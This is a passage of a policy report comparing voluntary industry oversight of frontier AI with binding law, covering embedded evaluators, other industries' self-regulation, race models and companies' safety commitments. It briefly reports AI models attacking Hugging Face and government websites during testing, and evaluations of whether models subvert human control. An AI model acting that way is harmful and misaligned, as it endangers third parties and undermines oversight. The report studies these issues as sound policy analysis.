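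The survey is also old, ending three years before ChatGPT's release. It counted enforcement mechanisms but didn't measure whether they changed anyone's behaviour. Marchant concedes that AI is a difficult case, because companies follow guidelines most readily when doing so helps their business. A rule against manipulating users could cost them money.

### Four ways to organise private oversight

Proposals for private oversight of AI differ mainly in who pays, who checks and who can punish.

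| Arrangement | Who pays | Who checks | Who can punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST risk framework | Taxpayers for the text, each company for applying it | The company itself | Nobody directly |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The company that wants a certificate | A certification firm | The certifier, by withholding the certificate |
| Industry standards body | Leading developers | The body's own testers, with government help on national security | Nobody at first; later, perhaps, exclusion from the US market |
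| Regulatory markets | Developers, as customers of a private regulator | The private regulator, which the government supervises | The private regulator; the government can revoke its licence |
| Insurance | Developers and deployers, through premiums | The insurer | The insurer, by charging more or refusing cover |

NIST, the US government's standards agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. An organisation that follows it puts named people in charge of AI risks, works out what could go wrong where the system will be used, measures those risks and decides which to deal with first. The framework has no pass mark, and NIST doesn't inspect the organisations that use it.

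Under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, a company sets up policies, risk assessments and records for its AI work, then hires an outside certification firm to inspect them. The certificate covers the company's procedures rather than the safety of any particular model, so a developer could hold one and still release a dangerous model.

Standards have more force when someone other than the standard-setter attaches a consequence to them. Ohio, Utah and several other states give organisations a defence against data-breach lawsuits if their security follows a recognised standard such as NIST's cybersecurity framework, according to *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026). This defence is valuable only because people can sue over data breaches.

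**An industry standards body.** In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an AI body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains that FINRA is a private non-profit, funded by its members' fees and overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Federal law requires almost every firm that trades shares for the public to join, so expulsion generally puts a firm out of that business.

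Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, describes Hassabis's plan. Leading developers would fund the body, and its board would include independent experts and people from the open-source community. The body would decide which models count as frontier models and test them for dangerous abilities. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models for testing at least 30 days before release. Once the tests were shown to work, they could become compulsory for any model distributed in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown if it found major risks, according to Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026).

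By September Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing such a body. Critics mostly object to the voluntary stage. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio wants a precise timetable for ending it, and independent audits of whether companies meet the standards. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei would skip it and have a federal agency that can block a release from the first day. Until membership is compulsory, Hassabis's body would be funded like FINRA but, unlike FINRA, could not expel anyone from the business.

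In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments set safety targets and license private regulators to meet them. Suppose a government wants driverless cars to cause no more than a certain number of accidents per million miles. It licenses several private regulators and requires every carmaker to hire one. The regulators choose their own methods and compete to meet the target cheaply. The government checks the results and revokes the licence of any regulator whose clients' cars crash too often.

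The government then needs to know only what result it wants, which helps when its officials understand the technology less well than the companies do. But a carmaker may prefer the least strict regulator. Credit-rating agencies had this problem before 2008. Banks paid them to rate the banks' mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later collapsed. Hadfield and Clark rely on government supervision to prevent this. Officials can judge a carmaker's regulator by counting accidents, but they need to know whether a chatbot's regulator is doing its job before the chatbot helps someone cause an engineered pandemic.

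Regulatory markets also need a statute to make companies hire a regulator, so they can't fill the gap before legislation. (The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House that OpenAI supports, would make outside evaluators compulsory.)

A hospital that buys insurance for its X-ray system gives the insurer a reason to care how well the system works. The insurer might charge less if a radiologist checks every scan, and raise the price after a run of missed tumours. Unlike a certification firm, the insurer loses money when it misjudges the risk. American insurers supported Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical equipment in the 1890s, for much the same reason.

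Insurance works only where someone would otherwise have to pay for the harm, so it depends on liability law. It also needs a record of past losses, which AI mostly lacks. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large American insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from some corporate policies. If one faulty model misreads scans in a thousand hospitals in the same week, the claims arrive together, and an insurer can't spread the cost as it does with house fires. The worst disasters could cause more damage than everything the developer owns is worth. Since the developer can't lose more than that, it has little reason to buy further cover.

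### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Private checks have already begun at two developers. Both had pledged outside audits in the White House accord of September 2026. In October and November, they announced agreements that put evaluators inside their offices.

Previously, outsiders had mostly tested models just before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that this is too late because a model can do damage while only the developer's staff are using it. Much of the risk also depends on how well the company monitors the model. A test of the finished product reveals little about internal use or monitoring.

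Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, company equipment and access similar to that of its own risk teams. OpenAI signed up METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, mostly on narrower terms. Apollo's six researchers have four months to examine whether OpenAI's models try to subvert human control and whether anyone would notice. Transluce has six weeks with a handful of models and a selection of OpenAI's internal tests. It can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

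Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" on 12 September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall short of that promise, and Transluce agrees that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Apollo's head of research went further, complaining that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo may therefore be unable to reach a conclusion.

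Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions in categories fixed beforehand, but it decides what belongs in them, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential material and delay publication, but it can't make Apollo remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

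Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious restriction, given Apollo's argument that danger can arise from internal use. Transluce will send its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Like METR and Apollo, it can also say publicly when OpenAI's restrictions affected its conclusions.

METR has already used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted the company's view that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

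Redactions matter more as the evidence becomes more sensitive. In a March review, METR (2026) judged that none of Anthropic's five redactions hid much the public needed to know. In November, Anthropic withheld from the public most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR disclosed this, which is much better than silence, but readers still have to take its word for what the evidence showed.

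Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks confidential audits aren't good enough for AI safety. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control, so auditors have no agreed standard to audit against. Financial auditors can keep a client's accounts confidential because everyone knows roughly what they checked and how. AI safety methods are still disputed, so other researchers need to see the evidence behind an evaluator's judgement to test it.

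The evaluators also differ in how much they depend on the companies. METR refuses cash from developers but accepts free use of their models. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that this access is a valuable gift, that METR's roughly 35 employees are far too few, and that the two organisations have close social ties and overlapping sources of funding. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges concludes that METR can't be a meaningful check. The November review is evidence against so strong a conclusion, though its finding, a possible early warning with a low risk of catastrophe, would not make Anthropic give up a product.

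Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot. Accenture, a consulting firm that is also evaluating Anthropic's models, has a larger commercial interest because it earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz compares its role to contract work.

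None of these evaluators can stop a release. Anthropic likens METR's staff to the examiners whom governments station inside large banks, but AI companies, unlike banks, can turn these voluntary testers away. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says outside testers can find faults but can't change a company's behaviour on their own. She calls for rules that would make companies fix what the testers find (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*).

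### The record in other industries

The chemical industry tried a voluntary code with almost no enforcement. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1988 the American industry's trade association launched Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental principles that its members had to adopt. For years the programme had no outside inspectors, and members faced little risk of expulsion.

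In "Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions" (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox used US government records of toxic emissions to compare members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, with other chemical companies. Members reduced their emissions more slowly than non-members. Dirtier companies had also been more likely to join, but comparing rates of improvement partly allows for that. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later matched members' plants with similar plants elsewhere, and in 2013 estimated that membership had raised pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16%. Neither study was an experiment, but both found worse results for members. Joining may have given companies a good reputation without requiring them to cut pollution.

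The nuclear industry did much better. American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Its teams inspect and grade every plant, and chief executives learn how their plants compare with others. The industry's mutual insurer uses the grades when setting premiums. Unplanned reactor shutdowns fell steeply over the following decades, although stricter government rules and longer experience presumably contributed.

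Joseph Rees's study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from nuclear companies' belief that one more accident could finish the whole industry. But fear and peer pressure weren't always enough. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant in 1987 after learning that control-room operators had slept on duty. INPO then put pressure on the owner's board, and senior executives left.

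Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found a similar pattern on a larger scale in "Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic" (2010). They studied American industrial sites, some of which had committed to look for and report their own breaches of environmental law. Sites were more likely to keep that commitment when inspectors closely watched them and their competitors. They were less likely to keep it if they had a poor compliance record or had made it under an explicit threat of penalties. Short and Toffel concluded that self-policing can't replace enforcement.

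FINRA shows that an organization can have legal powers and not use them. In 2021 it gained the power to restrict high-risk brokerages. Kahn reports that a consulting firm that works with securities lawyers identified at least 13 that seemed to qualify, but that FINRA restricted none in the first year. A former head of enforcement has said that some large firms find it cheaper to pay FINRA's fines than to comply.

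How an auditor is paid also makes a large difference. Factories in Gujarat, India, used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors, who routinely reported readings just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo and colleagues described a two-year experiment there in "Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors" (2013). For some factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked a sample of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories then cut their pollution.

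### Which conditions AI meets

The AI industry has some of the conditions that made INPO work. Only a few companies build frontier models, so they can watch one another, and a disaster at one could bring restrictions on all of them. But American power companies in 1979 mostly had local monopolies, so they could share safety lessons without helping a competitor. AI developers compete for the same customers. Anthropic's redactions in November show that the evidence most useful for judging a risk can also be what a company most wants to keep from its rivals.

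American developers also have no equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission behind them. The government intervened case by case in June 2026, and Short and Toffel's evidence suggests that a company that joins a scheme because it fears the next intervention is less likely to follow through. Europe is better placed because the AI Office can now enforce the AI Act, but the office's powers are weakest over research and testing before release, where embedded evaluators could add most.

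The companies could fix some weaknesses without any new law. They could pay evaluators through a common fund that doesn't let a company choose its own evaluator, as in Gujarat, and sign contracts that prevent companies from ending an assessment early. It would be harder for them to provide a reliable measure of whether a frontier model might escape human control.

Private certification is more likely to work for hospitals and banks that use AI. A certifier could compare an X-ray system's readings with later diagnoses and withdraw approval if the system misses too many tumours. Hospitals and banks already have regulators and insurers who could require that approval.

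## The argument that only binding rules will do

METR's evaluators work inside Anthropic because the company lets them in, and Apollo couldn't make OpenAI widen its access. People who think only binding rules will do believe the basic flaw in private oversight is that a company can end an examination it doesn't like. They want rules that a court or agency can enforce whether or not the company agrees.

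### Who wants binding rules

Tom Wheeler chaired the US Federal Communications Commission under President Obama and now writes for the Brookings Institution. "Power does not regulate itself," Wheeler wrote in *The empty national AI policy framework* in the spring of 2026. He asked whether the rules for AI would come from those who wield its power or from "democratic institutions answerable to the public". In September he applied the argument to frontier developers in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*. A month later, in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026), he objected that the White House accord let companies define the scope of their own oversight.

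Wheeler's complaint is about democratic authority, so good behaviour by companies wouldn't answer it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, is more worried about incentives. In *The path for federal frontier AI governance*, the group accepts that developers' expertise should inform the rules, but says that companies that might gain from weak oversight can't be the ones to write them.

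The incidents of summer 2026 strengthened the case for binding rules. AI models attacked Hugging Face and government websites in Australia and the United States while their developers were still testing them. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) points out that none of these models had been released and concludes that the law must cover development itself. The victims weren't customers, so they had signed no contract and couldn't have protected themselves by choosing a more careful supplier.

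In November, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories say that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". They also accuse the company of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". The group published the statement the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, and more than 1,000 people had signed within a week, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*. (Hendrycks runs the Center.)

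The statement supports only half of the case for binding rules, because it says that people shouldn't trust a company's description of itself but doesn't call for any law. It could hardly have called for one, since the signatories include the head of PauseAI US, which wants to halt frontier development, and Guillaume Verdon, a founder of a movement to speed it up. Anthropic has long answered such criticism by saying that powerful AI is coming anyway, so it is better to have safety-minded developers at the frontier.

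Microsoft did call for a law. On 8 December 2026 its president, Brad Smith, wrote that the technology industry had "created a system that no one within it controls", as Giella (2026) reported in *Microsoft warns AI companies can't be trusted to police themselves*. The proposals in Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) include compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release. Cloud companies would have to check who is renting very large amounts of computing power. Governments would also gain the authority, in advance, to restrict a dangerous model's deployment or its access to computing power.

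Smith said it was "imperative" for governments to put dangerous capabilities off limits. The framework's summary contains a more cautious call for an "evidence-based conversation" about whether to do so.

### Why a company would ask for rules on itself

Like Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic want binding rules. OpenAI is asking Congress for mandatory national safety requirements, as Lehane (2026) explains in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, and Anthropic has circulated a draft bill. Giella reports that Amodei would go further than Smith and require a waiting period before some deployments, while OpenAI is warier of letting the government block a model.

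Some of the reasons companies might want binding rules are respectable. A law would restrain their less careful competitors too. It can be more predictable than the case-by-case interventions that Axios described in June. A federal law could replace differing state laws, which would save companies money but might leave the public with less protection.

Large companies may support binding rules because the rules protect them from smaller competitors. Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft doesn't follow the AI safety rules it just pitched to Congress*, thinks Microsoft's campaign looks like "pulling up the ladder on smaller rivals". If compliance costs $5 million a year, a company with revenue of $5 billion spends a thousandth of it on compliance, while a start-up with revenue of $10 million spends half.

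How far this applies to Microsoft depends on the proposal. Compulsory testing would cover only the most advanced models, which few start-ups can afford to build. But Microsoft also wants every AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) to have a distinct identity, an accountable owner and limited permissions. Those requirements could apply to thousands of small businesses, and Microsoft sells software for managing agents' identities. It also wants governments to build on practices "already emerging across industry", which would suit the companies that already follow them.

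Anthropic's critics say its draft bill would require too little of the company. Under the draft, which leaked in October, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a dangerous model. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal lobbying, defended this requirement as a guard against abuse of a substantial power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thinks that officials must be able to block the model first and argue about it afterwards, and that the draft appears to put the company's business interests first. Cimino promised to revise the part of the draft that would override state laws.

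A binding rule can still demand very little, as state AI legislation suggests. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI bills up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the strictest bills had failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Companies may have got the laws they wanted, or legislators may have preferred rules that they already knew companies could follow.

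Endicott also accuses Microsoft of not following its own proposals. That is embarrassing, but it doesn't show that Microsoft is insincere, because a company can honestly want a rule that it would be foolish to follow alone.

### Two developers in a race

Suppose two developers, A and B, are each about to release a model. Each can be careful and test thoroughly, or rush. The numbers show how well each does after paying for tests and winning or losing customers.

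| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A rushes** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 4 by rushing and 3 by being careful. If B rushes, A gets 1 by rushing and 0 by being careful. A therefore does better by rushing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both rush and get 1, although both would have got 3 by being careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even if neither developer is greedy or reckless, and a promise to be careful doesn't change the payoffs.

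A penalty can make being careful the better choice. Suppose a regulator always catches a developer that rushes and fines it 2. Rushing now brings A 2 instead of 4 if B is careful, and −1 instead of 1 if B rushes. Being careful still brings A 3 or 0, so it is now the better choice in both cases. Any certain penalty greater than 1 has this effect, because rushing never brings a developer more than 1 extra. If the regulator catches only one offender in four, the fine has to exceed 4 to deter a company that cares about its average result.

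Companies already face this kind of competitive pressure. *Adapting financial regulation's institutional model* recounts that Anthropic explained a change to its commitment to pause partly by saying that competitors were "blazing ahead".

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned skill level and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of skill minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

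Three other quantities matter. The number of teams is *n*. Enmity, *e*, measures how much each team would mind a rival's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster). The range of possible skill is *μ*, and the larger it is, the less a team gains by cutting corners.

A team that trims its safety slightly is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it wins. When no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, these effects balance at

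*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*),

or at full safety if that comes to more than 1. With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, two teams settle on a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If the two teams mind each other's success only half as much, the danger disappears. These percentages follow from the assumptions and aren't forecasts, but they show which way each factor pushes.

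Unlike A and B, the teams fear the disaster themselves, which restrains them. When skill matters much more than cutting corners, they take every precaution without any law, so the model supports binding rules only for some races. It also poses a problem for people who worry about incumbents. Fewer teams usually means less danger, so a rule that drove out small developers could be anti-competitive and still make the race safer.

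If each of the two teams in the example knows its own skill level, or both teams' levels, the chance of disaster rises from a half to two thirds. A law requiring developers to publish the capabilities of their unreleased models might therefore speed up a race. The result doesn't apply to publishing safety measures, because the teams in the example never learn about each other's precautions before choosing their own.

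### Promises with a penalty attached

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, agree that races to develop AI can be dangerous but doubt that punishing every risk-taker is the solution. In their model, careful developers spend more and move more slowly, while careless ones risk a disaster that wipes out their winnings. Developers tend to copy whichever strategy has been doing well.

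In the model's main example, careless developers move one and a half times as fast as careful ones. If the careless developers' chance of disaster is above about 78%, fear of disaster is enough to make developers careful. Between about 33% and 78%, everyone would do better if all were careful, but self-interest leads them to rush. Below about 33%, in the model, everyone does better by rushing. A penalty on all risk-taking would help in the middle range but suppress useful work in the lowest range. Regulators often can't tell which range they are in, which is Collingridge's dilemma again.

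Han and colleagues therefore let developers choose whether to sign a safety agreement. The other signatory or an outside institution can punish only those that sign and then break it. Developers that refuse to sign can take risks freely, but signatories stop being careful when they deal with them, so refusing gives them no advantage over a careful rival. In the simulations, this reduced rushing in the middle range without suppressing it in the lowest. But when punishment was weak, some developers signed the agreement and then broke it.

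The same idea works for A and B. Suppose they can sign a contract that imposes a fine of 2 on whoever rushes, and suppose each will rush unless the other signs. A developer that refuses to sign gets 1, because its rival rushes too. One that signs and then rushes gets 4 minus the fine, leaving it with 2. One that signs and keeps its word gets 3, so both have reason to sign.

This is a good reply to people who think every developer must face the same compulsory rule, but it doesn't justify promises without penalties. The White House accord is closer to such a promise, and Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight to succeed. Private contracts might supply the penalties, though competitors who agreed to slow down together would have to comply with antitrust law.

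All these models leave out things that could make developers more careful. A and B meet only once, but real developers release new AI systems every few months. Suppose that after each release there is some chance of another, and that once one developer rushes, both rush from then on. A developer that rushes first gains 1 now and loses 2 on every later release, so both do better to stay careful if the chance of another release is at least one in three. This holds only if each developer can see that the other has rushed, and if the next release could not decide the whole race, as some developers expect self-improving AI to do.

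Reputation could work in a similar way. Han and colleagues mention it as a possible punishment but don't model it. A hospital that hears a developer has broken a promise might buy from another company, which would penalize the developer without involving a regulator.

The most serious omission is harm to the public, and leaving it out makes developers look safer than they are. In Han and colleagues' model, a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk, so a 30% chance of disaster can count as acceptable. That might be acceptable if the disaster is a failed product, but it plainly isn't if the disaster is an attack on a hospital's computers. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster hurts every team, but the model still leaves out the public, which has the most to lose.

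### Ethics washing

A system of promises works only if people can tell which promises are real, and critics have long suspected that many aren't. In "Ethics as an Escape from Regulation" (2018), Ben Wagner argued that companies and governments were turning to ethics as an easier alternative to law, and could pick whichever principles suited them. He connected this to "ethics washing", the use of ethical language to look responsible and avoid regulation. The Center for AI Policy's *Should Big Tech Determine if AI Is Safe?* makes the same charge, calling corporate AI guidelines "little more than techwashing" unless outsiders can enforce them.

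Elettra Bietti agreed in "From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing" (2020) that companies misuse ethics in this way. But she thought some critics went too far by treating all ethical work in the industry as a trick. People need moral reasoning to decide what a law should require, so dismissing it altogether would weaken the case for regulation too.

Conduct is easier to observe than motives. Wagner proposed asking whether outsiders take part, whether anyone independent oversees the programme, and whether the company says how its principles relate to existing law. Tech Policy Press' *How to avoid repeating the self-regulatory fallacy with AI* applied a similar test to the voluntary commitments that AI companies made at the White House in 2023, and argued that the companies' safety testing would be less effective unless independent experts validated it.

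A promise is also better evidence of sincerity when it is expensive to keep. One that a company keeps after losing a large customer is hard to explain as publicity. By this standard, Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits on military use looks sincere. It is much weaker evidence of whether the company would slow its research, which is what the signatories of the November statement are complaining about.

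The best evidence of a company's sincerity is probably how it responds when a legislator offers to make its promise compulsory. A company engaged in ethics washing would praise the principle and lobby against the bill. A sincere company might still object to bad drafting, but it should be able to say which version it would accept. OpenAI and Anthropic have both supported some legislation, which counts against the original charge of avoiding law altogether. The dispute is now over whether they want laws that would really constrain them. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants regulation but doesn't want to leave its design to those two companies.

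Sincerity doesn't settle whether voluntary measures are harmless. An honest programme can also reduce public support for a law, as some experiments suggest.

### The case against early rules

Opponents of early rules may agree that promises are weak and companies are self-interested, but still think a law written now would do more harm than good. City Journal, a conservative magazine, argued in June 2026 that self-regulation offers "the best prospect for sensible measures".

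Bad rules are hard to remove. In 2009 the EU changed its privacy law so that websites needed consent before placing most cookies, the small files that track visitors. Websites responded with pop-up banners, which most people click away without reading. The European Commission proposed a replacement law in 2017, abandoned it in 2025 and proposed another fix that November. Disagreement among governments about what should come next was enough to keep the banners in place, even without anyone defending them. A bad AI rule might be even harder to remove, because companies that had paid to comply would have a reason to keep it as a barrier to newcomers.

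Legislators could give a rule an expiry date, or require a result instead of a method. But, as with regulatory markets, they would need a way to measure that result, and there is still no way to do this for loss of human control. A compulsory test that measures the wrong thing could be worse than none if officials and customers took a pass as proof of safety.

Regulation also tends to hurt small companies most. In "GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps" (2022), Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied apps in Google's store before and after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018. They estimated that the law drove out about a third of existing apps and halved the number of new ones. Some of those apps may have deserved to go, but many of their makers were presumably too small to pay for legal advice. This is a strong objection to imposing detailed duties on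 everyone who uses AI, but a weak one to testing a handful of frontier models, whose developers already spend billions.

Delay also harms people, though the harm is harder to see. If an X-ray system would catch tumours that radiologists miss, some patients will die because of a year of extra testing. People blame regulators for approving dangerous products but rarely for delaying good ones, which gives regulators a reason to be too cautious.

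A national law also doesn't bind rivals in other countries. Suppose A's government fines it 2 for rushing and B's government has no such fine. A will be careful and B will rush, so A gets 0 and B gets 4. A is worse off than with no law, when both rushed and it got 1. The public now has one careful developer instead of none, but that helps little if A's customers move to B. Revell (2026) reports in *Top AI companies call for safety measures* that concern about China is part of the American debate for this reason.

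A government can close part of this gap by regulating whatever is sold in its territory, as the EU does, but those rules don't cover a model that a foreign company uses only in its own country. Microsoft wants countries to agree on common standards, as they did for aircraft, and Smith says cooperation between the United States and China is especially necessary. Either government can start without the other, but each will find the burden of regulation easier to justify at home if the other also regulates.

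The US government has intervened in AI without waiting for Congress, as the export controls on Anthropic's models showed. A statute could give developers a published standard and a court to appeal to. Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, want one for another reason. Many Americans don't trust AI, and the two authors think only swift action by Congress can restore that trust. But a statute might just add another hurdle. Cimino said Anthropic's draft wouldn't replace the government's power to use export controls.

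## Do AI companies keep their safety promises?

Until Congress passes a statute, most of the safety testing that American developers do before a release depends on their own promises. They have made such promises since 2023, long enough for outsiders to check some of them. Checking is difficult because most of the evidence comes from the companies.

### The 2023 White House commitments

Seven companies made the first set of promises to President Biden's White House in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

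The companies made eight commitments. They would attack their own models to find dangerous abilities, which is called red-teaming, and share what they learned about risks with governments and each other. They would guard their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copied them could run the model without the developer's safeguards. They would reward outsiders who reported flaws, label AI-made images and sound, and publish what their models could and couldn't do. They also promised to research harm to society and work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

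The White House called the companies' promises "an important bridge to government action" in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). According to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the companies intended to keep them until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but nobody withdrew the promises.

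Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked all 16 companies. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two team members independently answered every question for every company, and the whole team settled the disagreements. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised, so press reports and leaks didn't count.

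The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30 (83.3%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with 13.3%. Small gaps between companies, such as the single point between OpenAI and Anthropic, mean little because the two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of the answers.

The answers to individual questions are more interesting than the totals.

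| What companies promised | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
| Report uses for which their models are unsuitable | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Red-team all the kinds of risk listed | 2 |
| Share information with the government | 2 |
| Empower their trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
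| Support efforts to help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Every company publishes what its models can do and uses that information to sell them. Far fewer could show that they had given a safety team real authority or given government testers access, neither of which attracts customers.

Companies scored worst on model weight security, averaging 17%, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero. (One line in the paper gives the average as 22.9%, but the individual scores fit the lower figure.) Only Anthropic showed that it had a programme against insider threats.

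A company that scored zero may still have guarded its weights. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and companies have good reason to keep security details from thieves. Some of the 16 mostly don't develop models, so they have little to steal. Some safety work does go unpublished. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer outside the White House scheme, has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability without publishing the results, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). But for each question about weights, at least one company had published enough to earn the point, so the others could probably disclose more without weakening their security.

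The scoring could also be too lenient. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a helpful step even when a company's other conduct worked against it. Meta, for example, earned the child-protection point for its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Four of the 30 questions concern labelling images and sound, so a company that makes only text models receives 13 percentage points without taking any action.

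These scores don't show whether the promises changed what companies did. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, OpenAI's 83.3% partly reflects how closely the White House's text matched what the company was already doing. Measuring the effect of the promises would require comparing signatories with similar companies that never signed, or with their own conduct before July 2023.

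### Frameworks and grades

The next set of promises was easier to check. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more signed later. The 20 signatories included companies from China, South Korea, France and the United Arab Emirates as well as the large American developers.

Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In a framework, a developer states which capabilities would make a model dangerous and which safeguards each capability would require. The signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the limits they had set.

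In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Ten had signed at the Seoul summit and Magic and Nvidia had joined later, so 60% of the twenty signatories had kept their most basic promise. Some published late. xAI, for example, had only a draft when the Paris summit opened and published its final version in August 2025. The eight signatories missing from METR's list included Mistral, Samsung and Zhipu.

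As Zhang and colleagues explain, a California law has required every large frontier developer since January 2026 to publish a safety framework and follow it. Each company still largely decides what goes into its framework, including the thresholds, which it can later change.

Several organisations grade companies on their safety work. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence, asked a panel of experts to grade eight developers for its *AI Safety Index* of December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, and Google DeepMind got a C. Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) each got a D, and Alibaba Cloud got a D−. No company got higher than a D for its plans to keep control of AI that exceeds human abilities.

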